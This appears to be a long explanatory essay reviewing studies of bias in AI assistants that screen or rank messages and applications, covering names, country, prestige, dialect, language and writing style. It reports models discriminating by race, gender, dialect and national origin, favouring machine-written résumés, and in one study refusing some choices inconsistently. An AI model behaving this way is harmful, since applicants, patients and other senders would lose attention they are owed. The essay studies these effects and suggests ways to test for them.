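Nine of the later models favoured Black names, although the Gemini and Grok results are weak enough that they could be flukes in a study of 14 models. The gender test used 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo was again the exception, the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the other 12 favoured women, and Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 5.8 points is the largest in the study.

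OpenAI's models moved from favouring White names (GPT-3.5-turbo) to slightly favouring Black ones (GPT-4o-mini) to no clear preference (GPT-5.4-mini), and their gender gaps followed the same pattern. The gender gap in Anthropic's Haiku models fell from 5.8 points to 0.4. These changes fit Gao and colleagues' suggestion that developers first overcorrected and then improved their methods. Release date doesn't explain every difference, though. Meta's two Llama models came out within months of each other, but the small one has the largest race gap of any later model and the large one has almost none.

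The claim that bias reversed between generations is less certain than the individual results, because it rests on a single model from 2023, GPT-3.5. An, Huang and colleagues found that this model favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. With a different prompt, its results might have looked much like those of the newer models. Gao and colleagues also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, but the correlation is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results and falls to roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo.

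The setting was also narrow. Every job was entry-level, every prompt had the same wording, and every answer was a single word. The researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that some models can do before they answer, so the results may not hold for an assistant that uses it. The only racial comparison was between Black and White names. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, a far larger difference than changing the name produced. Something other than the candidates probably differed between those two runs.

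A model can respond to names without favoring either race overall. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of the total, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Those pairs divided almost evenly between the races, 871 to 904. Some of the differences may be noise, since models that run on a company's servers can give slightly different answers to identical prompts. The experiment did not compare two White names, which would have shown how much was noise. If the names caused most of the differences, thousands of real applicants could lose an interview because of their names, and an audit of racial averages alone would not detect the problem.

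### When race and gender don't simply add up

An, Huang and colleagues measured an average penalty of only 0.07 points for Black applicants because two larger differences nearly cancelled out. Black men scored 0.30 points lower than White men, while Black women scored 0.16 points higher than White women. An auditor who tested only for race would have missed most of the penalty for Black men. One who tested only for gender would have found a preference for women, but not that it was three times as large among Black applicants as among White ones.

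Researchers call such effects intersectional, meaning that a combination of traits has an effthat neither trait predicts by itself. If the effects of race and gender simply added together, a Black name would lower a man's score and a woman's score by the same number of points. An, Huang and colleagues later tested four more models. In *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), they report that all five models favoured women and that most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

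Black men also did worst in Wilson and Caliskan's experiment. White men beat them in every test, whereas White women beat Black women in 48.1% of tests and lost to them in 25.9%. But Haim and colleagues found the worst outcomes for Black women. Studies of employers also disagree. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the penalty for having a Black name was about the same for men and women overall, but in sales jobs it was about twice as large for men as for women. Kline and colleagues found a penalty 1.4 points larger for women.

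This leaves a gap in the evidence on newer models. Gao and colleagues made profiles for all four combinations of race and gender, but they report the results for race and gender separately. A model that shows no overall difference by race could still favour Black women and rate Black men lower by the same amount.

### What one or two points amount to

If an employer uses a model to screen two equally qualified groups of 500,000 applicants, one with White names and one with Black names, a gap of one percentage point in the interview rate means 5,000 fewer interviews for the disfavoured group. A two-point gap means 10,000 fewer. No individual applicant could detect this, because most would have received the same answer under either name.

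As in the 40-message inbox, a gap of the same size matters more when fewer people get through. A drop of two percentage points in a group's reply rate reduces its chance of a reply by 4% if the office would otherwise answer half of the group's requests, and by half if it would otherwise answer only 4% of them.

Small differences in scores can have surprisingly large effects at a cut-off. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average penalty of 0.3 points is more like six in every 100 Black men losing five points than all of them losing 0.3. If the cut-off is 80, someone who would have scored exactly 80 is then rejected instead of interviewed. About 35% of applicants reached that cut-off, and An, Huang and colleagues estimated that with it, Black men's chances were 1.4 percentage points lower than White men's, while Black women's were 1.7 percentage points higher.

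Gaps can also build up over several decisions. Suppose each request has to pass a filter, a ranking and a caseworker's summary, and 90% of one group's requests and 88% of another's get through each stage. After all three stages, 73% of the first group's requests and 68% of the second's are left. The gap has grown from two percentage points to nearly five.

### From job applications to emails and tickets

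Most of this evidence concerns hiring, and there are reasons to expect both larger and smaller effects in an inbox.

A three-line email gives a model less evidence to weigh against the sender's name than a full-page résumé does. When Wilson and Caliskan cut their résumés down to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63% to 85%. Haim and colleagues found a similar pattern in car prices, where the gaps were widest when the model had no information about the car. The sender's name may therefore have the most influence when a message is vague, such as "please call me, it's important". A clear deadline might reduce that influence, as an estimated value did for the car prices, but none of these experiments tested that.

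On the other hand, hiring is an unusual case because developers know that people will test it. Gao and colleagues took their names from lists used by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Kline and colleagues. A recent model was very likely trained on text about those experiments, so its good behaviour with Lakisha's job application may not extend to her complaint about a boiler. In hiring, the model also has to judge how good a person is, which invites stereotypes about ability, while in triage it usually judges how soon a problem needs attention. The legislators' treatment of DeShawn shows that people can discriminate even when merit is irrelevant, but models may not do the same. Tests on requests other than job applications are newer, and at least one from 2026 found no significant name effect.

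The format of the task also matters. Gao and colleagues had models judge one candidate at a time, so the models never had to choose between Emily and Lakisha. An assistant that ranks 40 messages in one prompt must compare them, and a preference too weak to change a yes into a no could still decide which of two similar messages comes first.

A test on a personal inbox would also have to use the names of two strangers, since the user's friends may fairly go first.

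## Do the sender's rank, wealth and country change the result?

Models can also respond to a sender's job, employer and country, which are sometimes relevant to a request, while a first name almost never is.

### A professor with one copy to share

AlDahoul and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a real inbox. They told five language models to act as a university professor who had received emails from strangers asking for a paywalled research article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV.

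AlDahoul and colleagues first ran a pilot in which each model saw one request at a time, from someone in a richer or a poorer country. The models approved every request, so the pilot showed no preference, but the models never had to choose between requests. The researchers therefore switched to a forced-choice test, in which the model may grant only one of several requests.

They paired requesters from 32 countries in the Global North with requesters from 80 in the Global South. These labels roughly separate rich countries from poor ones, although the published list they used puts Qatar and Singapore in the South. Both requesters in a pair had the same academic rank: undergraduate, PhD candidate, postdoctoral researcher (a temporary post after a PhD) or tenured professor (a permanent post). They tested all five models on each of the 2,560 country pairs, for every resource and rank and with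 the two requesters listed in both orders, for a total of 307,200 prompts.

The prompt described both requests as equally polite and included the instruction to "avoid arbitrary decision-making". Since the requesters differed only in country and position on the list, the prompt came close to encouraging the model to choose by country.

### Which country the models chose

The table shows how often each model chose the Global South requester, averaged over both list orders. The last column gives the estimated rate if the two countries were equally rich, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

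| Model | Chose the Global South requester | At equal national income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% (50–70) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% (36–59) |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% (23–49) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 13% (8–20) |
| Gemma 3n | 14.9% | 11% (6–19) |

The three large commercial models favoured senders from the Global South, and the two small ones favoured senders from the Global North. Small models can run on a laptop or phone without sending mail to a company's servers, so they are natural candidates for a private email assistant.

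These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong it is. A model that slightly favoured poorer countries, but did so every time, would score 100%. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether one relevant sentence from the other requester, such as "my library has cancelled its subscription", would have reversed the choice.

Llama's choices depended heavily on list order. It chose the first requester 95% of the time when that person came from the Global North and 55% of the time when they came from the Global South. Averaging the two orders mostly cancels the position bias and leaves a preference for the North, but a real assistant would receive the messages in only one order. For Global South requesters asking for an article, position mattered far more than country. Llama chose them in 71–87% of cases when they came first and 7–14% when they came second, depending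 on academic rank.

AlDahoul and colleagues compared the models' choices with each country's GDP per person to find out whether the models were responding to the regional label or to wealth. For the three large models, the odds of choosing the requester from the Global South fell by a factor of nine or ten when that person's country was ten times richer. For example, if GPT-4o chose someone from a country with a GDP of $1,000 per person 90% of the time, it would choose someone from a country with $10,000 per person only about half the time against the same rival. These models chose requesters from Rwanda and Uganda in nearly every comparison, but rarely chose those from rich Gulf states. At equal incomes, Claude had no clear preference, Gemini weakly preferred the South, and GPT-4o leaned towards the North.

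Income had little or no effect on Llama and Gemma, which favoured the North even when both countries were equally rich. Models, mostly these two, gave reasons for choosing Northern requesters such as a "strong academic tradition" and a "robust research ecosystem". These reasons appeal to prestige, and if anything, someone with access to good libraries needs the article less.

The large models' preference is easier to defend, at least for articles, because a country's wealth is some evidence of whether a researcher can get past a paywall. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*, surveyed 376 researchers in 76 countries. In the Global North, 83% had institutional access to journals from Elsevier, a large publisher, compared with 62% in the Global South. In a random pair with one researcher from each group, there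 is about a 32% chance that only the Southern researcher lacks access and about an 11% chance that only the Northern one does. As with the housing claimants, it would still be better to ask the requester, in this case whether their library has the journal.

The large models favoured the Global South most strongly for articles and least for CVs. When two tenured professors wanted the CV, GPT-4o and Claude chose the professor from the Global South only about half the time. This looks like sensitivity to need, since national income is much less relevant to a request for a CV, but the CV prompt was also the only one that said why the requesters wanted the item (for a study of AI in hiring). The type of resource may therefore not explain the difference.

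In 3.3% of its answers, Claude picked neither person, typically explaining that choosing by nationality alone would be discrimination. It did not apply this objection consistently, because the objection applies equally to the other 96.7% of answers, in which it chose someone. Claude refused in 8.2% of the dataset prompts but only 0.1% of the article prompts, and in 5.7% of prompts that listed the Northern requester first but only 1.0% of those that listed the Southern one first.

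### PhD candidates before professors

In another experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues gave the models four requesters from the same country, one of each rank, and ran every prompt with the list in five orders. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions, and Gemini did so at least 93% of the time for every resource. Llama chose the PhD candidate in 98.8% of decisions about articles, but in only 39.8% of those about CVs. Claude favoured PhD candidates for articles and datasets and tenured professors for CVs. Gemma favoured postdoctoral researchers for CVs but did not consistently favour any rank for articles or datasets.

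So the models did not simply defer to seniority. They mostly cited need when they chose PhD candidates, such as being at a time-sensitive and vulnerable stage of a career. But the descriptions differed in more than rank. The PhD candidate was "conducting dissertation research" and the undergraduate was working on a final-year project, while the other two had only a title. The models mentioned the dissertation in 89% of their explanations for choosing the PhD candidate. A stated purpose is a fair reason to put someone first, so part of the preference for PhD candidates may be a preference for requests that give more information.

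That can't be the whole explanation, because the undergraduate also had a purpose, yet the models chose the undergraduate in only 355 of 8,288 decisions. In 353 of those 355, the undergraduate was first on the list.

The order of the requests could also change the result sharply, which the averages don't show. With the undergraduate first and the PhD candidate second, Claude gave the article to the PhD candidate in 96% of countries. With the undergraduate first and the tenured professor second, it gave the article to the undergraduate in 96%. Claude's overall figure of 78% for PhD candidates therefore averages four orders in which they nearly always got the article and one in which they almost never did. A real assistant would receive the requests in only one order, so it might not favour the PhD candidate at all.

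### How human authors answered similar requests

AlDahoul and colleagues took the idea from two email experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which invented PhD students wrote to published researchers. In the first, the students requested a copy of a paywalled article in 18,000 emails. Researchers answered 14.8% of the emails from a German student, 11.4% of those from a Nigerian student and 10.8% of those from a Pakistani student. The rank of the student's university made no significant difference. Nigerian and Pakistani students did better when the researcher worked in their own region.

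The other experiment sent 16,000 emails to authors who had promised in print to share their data on request. Authors answered 14.7% of emails from a White English student and 12.1% from a Black South African student. This time the university also mattered. Authors answered 14.4% of emails from English universities and 12.5% from South African ones. They answered 14.5% of emails from universities ranked around 150th in the world and 12.4% from those ranked below 1,000th.

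Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sharing data feels riskier than sharing an article, so authors look for signs that the requester is trustworthy. They may plausibly be treating status as one of those signs, which would explain why the university mattered only for data. But a university's world ranking is weak evidence of whether a particular student will handle a dataset properly. The risk of sharing data also doesn't explain why authors answered fewer Nigerian and Pakistani students who only wanted an article.

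Authors who replied to article requests provided the article about 89% of the time, and about 95% of replies to data requests were positive. Neither rate differed significantly between groups. The inequality came almost entirely from whose emails went unanswered, and a triage assistant takes over the job of sorting which emails get attention.

The large models seem to lean in the opposite direction from the human authors, while the small models lean the same way as the humans. But the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues varied names as well as countries, and the authors they contacted could answer everyone or no one. A gap of four percentage points in replies and an 87–13 split in forced choices might reflect preferences of similar strength.

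### Famous and obscure affiliations

Some of the clearest tests of how prestige affects judgment come from peer review, in which experts advise a journal on whether to publish a paper. The sign of prestige is usually the authors' university.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini assess ten published papers under invented authors' names, with each author placed at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. Papers attributed to the obscure universities received quality scores about 1% lower when the model acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer. As a reviewer, it recommended rejecting 7.2% of papers from the obscure universities, against 6.7% overall, a difference small enough to be chance given how many comparisons the study made. A more robust result is that women's risk of a recommended rejection,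 relative to men's, was 1.6 percentage points higher at the obscure universities than at the famous ones.

Howell and colleagues argue that because the text was identical, the university's name carried no information about the work, so any effect was bias. I think a defender of prestige could reasonably reply that reviewers can't see whether the authors ran the experiment as described, and that an institution's record might be evidence about that. But a model would need an accurate picture of institutions to use such evidence well. When Howell and colleagues had a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, invent CVs, it gave tenure far more often to academics at the famous universities, whereas tenure is in fact more common at less research-intensive ones.

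Other experiments found effects of different sizes. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), adding one sentence that described a paper as the work of a "world-leading lab" raised its score by 0.25 points on average, while "lesser-known institution" lowered it by 0.72. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two other models gave prestigious and obscure authors practically the same scores (7.44 and 7.38 from one, 7.13 and 7.08 from the other) and found errors equally often. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, separated a university's prestige from its country and found that each changed candidates' scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The wording of the cue may explain much of the difference, since telling a model outright that an institution is lesser-known is close to telling it that the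 work is likely to be weaker.

Prestige had larger effects when models had to choose a single option. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten papers for a research question. They then swapped the citation counts, author details and publication venues of prominent and obscure papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases, ranging from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models ran with their default settings, which usually include some random word choice, so some recommendations would probably have changed without the swap.

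But randomness doesn't explain the direction of the change. The prominent papers made up 30% of each list and received 52.1% of recommendations with their own details, but only 32.5% after the swap. The obscure papers' share rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Giving elite details to middling papers had much less effect, making the models only about 6% more likely to choose them than by chance.

In a pilot with three small models, Jinadu and colleagues found that the journal or conference that published a paper affected the models' choices most, and the authors' institution hardly at all. Publication in a selective venue is some evidence of quality, because reviewers have already checked the work. But the models were asked to find the paper that best addressed a question, and the title and abstract are a better guide to that.

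### Immigrants and software teams

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, tested status in a setting with much higher stakes. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as US immigration officers, and each model chose between two applicants 10,000 times. The applicants differed in nine ways, including occupation, country, education and job plans. Mao and Zhao then compared the models' choices with those people had made in an earlier experiment.

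Their statistical model gives each applicant a score, u, by adding up points for each characteristic. The chance of choosing applicant A over applicant B is then

$$\Pr(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

Two applicants with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. With everything else the same, the published estimates imply that people would choose a doctor over a janitor about 68% of the time, GPT-3.5 about 88% and GPT-4 about 94%. People would choose a German over an Iraqi about 70% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 63%, but GPT-4 about 48%, which is effectively no preference.

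The models' answers about countries were a poor guide to these choices. In separate interviews, both models rated Germany and France favourably and suggested that Iraqi, Sudanese and Somali applicants might need extra security checks. Yet GPT-4's choices did not penalise applicants from those three countries.

Occupation is relevant to a work visa, and a job contract, which had the largest effect of all, is even more relevant. But a doctor fleeing persecution has no better claim to safety than a janitor in the same position. Mao and Zhao estimated the average effect of occupation over all reasons for applying, so their results don't show whether the models gave it less weight when the applicant was fleeing persecution. Both models are also old, and newer ones may weigh these facts differently.

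Identity labels may also affect how models assign work, which resembles routing a request to a person or team. *Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) studies this in software development. It cites one earlier study that found geographical bias when models composed teams and assigned roles from developers' online profiles, and another that found gender stereotypes in who received which task. Parziale and colleagues describe both studies as exploratory. A developer's location can be relevant if the team needs people in the same time zone, but it is irrelevant to who should lead.

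### Job titles and valuable customers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies a sender's job title, executive rank or value as a customer and measures how a model prioritises their email or support ticket. Researchers have varied patients' insurance, housing and income in medical triage, but those experiments are not a good substitute because a help desk has different reasons for putting people first. The academic experiments are not a good substitute either, because a model that favours a PhD candidate over a professor because the candidate is at a vulnerable stage may still favour a chief executive over a warehouse assistant.

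A simple test of rank would give the assistant two tickets from employees locked out of their accounts, one signed by the chief financial officer and the other by a warehouse assistant. The executive's lockout might well be more urgent, for example because it holds up the payroll, so both tickets should say that twelve colleagues will be paid late unless someone restores access by noon. If the assistant still puts the executive first, whichever ticket it sees first, it is probably responding to the prestige of the title. To test for wealth, the tickets could come from customers and differ only in how much each account spends, with no instruction from the operator to favour large accounts and no paid service level that would justify doing so.

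The model should rank the tickets together, since scoring them separately could hide a preference. Testers could then make the warehouse assistant's problem gradually worse to measure how much extra urgency it takes to outweigh the title.

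## Do language, dialect and writing style change the result?

An operator can remove names, titles and addresses before a model ranks the messages, but the writing still gives clues about the sender. A message may be in Somali or English, in a dialect or the standard form, carefully edited or full of typos, and written by a person or a chatbot. A model may understand some languages less well than others, or associate a dialect with a negative stereotype. It may also take a casual style as a sign that the problem is minor, or prefer prose that resembles its own.

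### The same text in another language

To test whether models judge the same text alike in different languages, Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models matching sets of answers, translations, summaries and dialogue in 25 languages altogether. Every text was a reference answer that people had already accepted as correct, so an ideal judge would have approved all of them in every language. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa:

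$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

P_o is how often the judge gives the same verdict on a text in two languages. P_e is how often the verdicts would match by chance, given how many texts the judge approves overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3 in their abstract, but their detailed results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

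Kappa is easy to misread because it can be low even when a model's verdicts rarely change between languages. GPT-3.5 scored only 0.14 on reading questions, but it approved 98% of the answers, so its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 for summaries, but it approved only 66% of them, and its verdicts in two languages differed about 21% of the time. If a housing office's assistant were that inconsistent, about one claim in five would get a different answer in another language.

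These figures measure unreliability, which can help a sender as easily as hurt one, but it varies by language. The models' verdicts in Spanish and German were fairly close to their verdicts in English, while those in languages with less training text, such as Telugu, often were not. Larger models and models with extra multilingual training were not reliably more consistent. Verdicts were also less consistent when the models gave grades than when they answered yes or no, so assistants that rate urgency from 1 to 10 may be less consistent too.

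The user's language can matter too. In *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for advice on universities, cities and holidays in six languages. In one example, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 out of 10 in English and 10 out of 10 in Chinese. Preferences for local options were common, though GPT-4 showed less bias in English than in other languages. If the same bias affects how a model ranks graduates, a recruiter who writes instructions in Chinese could get a different shortlist from a colleague who writes in English.

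### Names that models read as foreign

When an operator hides the sender's name, other people's names remain in the documents the sender submits. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as assistants to mortgage lenders. The researchers added a deposit labelled only "ACH CREDIT" and the payer's name to an invented bank statement, then asked which deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin. ACH is a US payment network, so "ACH CREDIT" gave little reason to suspect a foreign source.

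The models flagged 15.7% of the deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with other names. The table of average rates shows that the script also mattered a great deal.

| Language of the payer's name | In its own script | In Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 16% |
| French | – | 43% |
| Spanish | – | 50% |
| Hindi | 93% | 39% |
| Arabic | 93% | 43% |
| Chinese | 91% | 77% |

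Rewriting names in Latin letters (transliteration) helped people with Hindi and Arabic names much more than people with Chinese names. The effect also depended on the model. GPT-5.5 flagged 70% of the names in non-Latin scripts but none in Latin letters, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every Hindi, Arabic and Chinese name in either form.

Toles and colleagues used only ten names per language, and asking which deposits "could" be foreign invites speculation. Many of the flags seem to have been guesses. When they had the models rate their confidence in each flag from 1 to 5 and kept only the 5s, the gap between English and other names fell from 58 percentage points to 33.

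The names belonged to payers, so the experiment doesn't show how the models treat an applicant's own name. But an applicant whose relatives have Arabic names is more likely to receive deposits from people with such names, and each flag could mean more questions from the lender and a longer wait.

### How researchers test for dialect prejudice

Linguists have long used the matched-guise method to study prejudice against dialects. Listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters. When the same person records both, differences in the judgements can't come from the voice.

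In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method for language models. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. Neither version mentioned race. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

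For a word x, we can write the average difference over n pairs as

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid a_i)}{P(x\mid s_i)}$$

where a_i is the prompt with the African American English text and s_i is the prompt with the standard one. If "lazy" has a probability of 1.2% after the first and 1% after the second, the ratio is 1.2 and its logarithm is about 0.18. A positive q for an insult means that the model associates it more with the dialect.

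Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4. The models associated African American English with words more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded, including those from the 1930s. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

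When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Developers had trained both models on human feedback, which improved what GPT-3.5 associated with the group's name but had no clear effect on what it associated with the dialect. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against it.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) argues that the tweet pairs do not isolate dialect. The translators, online workers rather than linguists, were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and they often removed swear words without being asked. In more than 10% of pairs, the original had more swear words than the translation. A model that reacts badly to swearing would therefore look prejudiced against the dialect.

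This problem is serious, but it doesn't invalidate the result. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the tweets with ordinary tweets by other people rather than with translations. Hofmann and colleagues had already run a similar comparison, and its results were consistent overall, although people who speak different dialects may also tweet about different things. They also tested features of the dialect one at a time, such as "ain't" and "finna" (about to), and each evoked stereotypes.

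### Dialect results from newer models

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the prejudice has survived in newer models, though they leave its size uncertain.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models, which anyone can download, on 260 sentences in four kinds of English. The models judged the speaker as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. They were 74% more likely to choose "shady" for a neighbour who wrote African American English than for one who wrote the same thing in standard American English. They were 135% more likely to choose "foreign" for a neighbour who wrote Nigerian Pidgin. Yet their choices were slightly more favourable to tenants who wrote standard Nigerian English than to American ones, so signs of a link to Nigeria do not by themselves explain the results.

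The average effects were much smaller than in these examples, and only modestly larger than the differences found when the sentences merely said that someone liked red or blue. Some of the Pidgin results also look more like confusion than prejudice. The models were more likely to label a Pidgin-speaking tenant "unreliable", but the likelihood of "reliable" increased more. A language model also wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

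In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, standard English versions scored about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations higher than dialect versions for being articulate. Most gaps grew when the models rated both versions together. DeepSeek-V3's gaps grew by about half on average, but other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase. For some models, testing with separately scored messages would therefore understate the bias in an assistant that ranks messages together.

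Kondapally and colleagues used the same tweet pairs as Hofmann and colleagues, and found the largest gaps in how articulate, coherent and sophisticated the tweets seemed. Some of this difference may be real, because online workers had tidied up one version of each tweet. But the tidying doesn't easily explain why the models also rated the originals as less intelligent. Triage involves judging a problem rather than the writer's personality, and none of these experiments measured whether a low opinion of the writer lowers the urgency a model assigns to a request.

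### When the assistant misses the question

A dialect can also put a sender at a disadvantage without any stereotype. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, the shopping assistant on Amazon's US site, with questions that Amazon had suggested or reported from customers. A rule-based program rewrote the questions in five dialects, and the researchers also removed capitals and punctuation and added typos, producing 720 prompts. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions. Typos made its answers worse, especially in the dialects.

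Many of the errors came from leaving out "is" or "are", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. When a question about a product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got it wrong 6% of the time. When the question was "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus got it wrong 69% of the time, typically by searching for other jackets.

This error could do more harm in a support queue than in a shop, because a customer can see that Rufus has misunderstood and ask again, while someone whose ticket goes to the wrong team may only know that nobody has answered. It is easier to find and fix than a stereotype, because the right answer is known and the cause is a single missing word.

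### Typos, capitals and tone

The most direct evidence on writing style comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a model's advice with a clinician's. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, edited patients' messages without deliberately changing the medical facts. They used about 200 cases, some from simulated cancer patients and some from a medical forum on Reddit. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each message. The researchers then used the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, to record whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, come in for a visit, or have a test or other service.

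The table shows how often the advice about managing at home changed. Models sometimes change their answer when given the same message twice, so the figures are percentage points above that background rate. The last column covers cases in which clinicians had said the patient needed more care.

| Edit | Advice changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
|---|---|---|---|
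| Expressive wording ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Hesitant wording ("maybe", "I think") | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |

Typos changed the advice about as often as most other edits, but the changes leaned only slightly towards less care. Writing in lowercase, which many people do on a phone, shifted the advice further towards less care. Expressive wording had the largest effect, perhaps because the models treated it as exaggeration. But Llama-3-8B wrote the expressive and hesitant versions and may have changed more than the tone. The expressive versions were also 10–15% longer, and no edit changed only the length, so length may explain some of the effect.

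After most edits, the models changed their advice about visiting a clinician more often for women than for men, and were more likely to wrongly tell women that a visit was unnecessary. When Gourabathina and colleagues removed the patient's gender and asked each model to guess it from the remaining text, they still found gaps between the patients the model took for men and those it took for women. An assistant can therefore treat people differently because of a group it has guessed from their writing, even when the guess is wrong.

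Writing style affects people's choices too, but perhaps less than it affects models'. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students and four models answered the same three questions. Hesitant or expressive wording changed the models' choices more than the students'. But the students disagreed with one another more than the models did, so replacing the models with a single human reader would introduce a different kind of inconsistency.

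In *Green Shielding* (2026), adding a sentence that expressed urgency and anxiety to medical exam questions changed how well models answered them, but less than changes in content or format did. The models in the patient-message experiment are several generations old, and newer ones may handle lowercase and stray spaces better. An operator can easily check this by making the same kinds of edits to its own past messages and ranking them again.

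### A preference for machine-written text

Models may also favour a message because another model wrote it. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between products, academic papers and films, each described by a person or a model. The models consistently tended to choose the item that a model had described. This could partly be because the models wrote better descriptions.

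Xu, Li and Jiang tried to control for quality in *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, also from 2025. Models preferred résumés they had written themselves to those written by people or other models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. If 20% of the applicants who wrote their own were shortlisted, about 25% to 32% of those who used the employer's model would be.

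This preference can arise without any information about the sender, so hiding names and countries would not remove it. It is also hard to defend, because an applicant's choice of chatbot has nothing to do with the job.

People can respond to machine-written text in the opposite way. In the experiment with medical students, GPT-4 also turned case descriptions into simulated conversations and summaries. The students recommended less care after reading these versions, while the models' decisions changed little. The summaries may have left out important details, or a smooth account may sound less alarming. Either could also affect a caseworker who reads the assistant's summary instead of the sender's message.

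### Is clarity a fair reason to go first?

It is fair to prioritise a clearer message when the reader needs that clarity to act. A repair team can't visit a flat if the message doesn't say where it is. But if the address is missing, it is more sensible to ask for it than to leave the message at the bottom of the queue.

Many unpolished messages are clear. The message "no heat 3 days, baby here, flat 12" has no capitals or verb, but it contains everything the repair team needs, and may be much more informative than a graceful paragraph about "ongoing disappointment with the heating". A tester can check whether polish affects ranking by rewriting a rough message in fluent standard English without adding any facts. If the new version ranks higher, the assistant was favouring polish. That may be acceptable when the user wants good writing, as with applications for a press officer job, but not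 when someone needs a boiler repaired.

People writing in a second language are a harder case, because they may leave out facts as well as make mistakes. Someone who has dealt with offices in English all her life knows to mention an eviction date and a case number, while a newcomer with the same problem may write only that she has "trouble with the house". It is reasonable for an assistant to rank the first message higher, since it can't take account of facts it hasn't seen. But vague messages are also the most likely to leave out something serious. If the model can't tell what a sender means, it should ask or show the message to a person rather than assume the problem is minor.

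### Do AI writing tools level the field?

One reply, which has considerable merit, is that these differences will soon stop mattering because anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot to correct a message. A chatbot can put the missing "is" back into a question, fix capitalization and typos, and turn a paragraph of Somali into fluent English. For little money, it gives a night baker some of the help that a wealthier applicant might get from a professional editor. If everyone used such tools, polish would no longer distinguish senders, and assistants would have to rely more on content.

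Until then, the tools could widen some gaps. People who don't use them would compete against a growing number of polished messages. This group may well include many of the people an office most needs to hear from, such as someone writing from a shelter on a borrowed phone. If models prefer their own prose, applicants would also gain from guessing which model the employer uses, or paying for several models.

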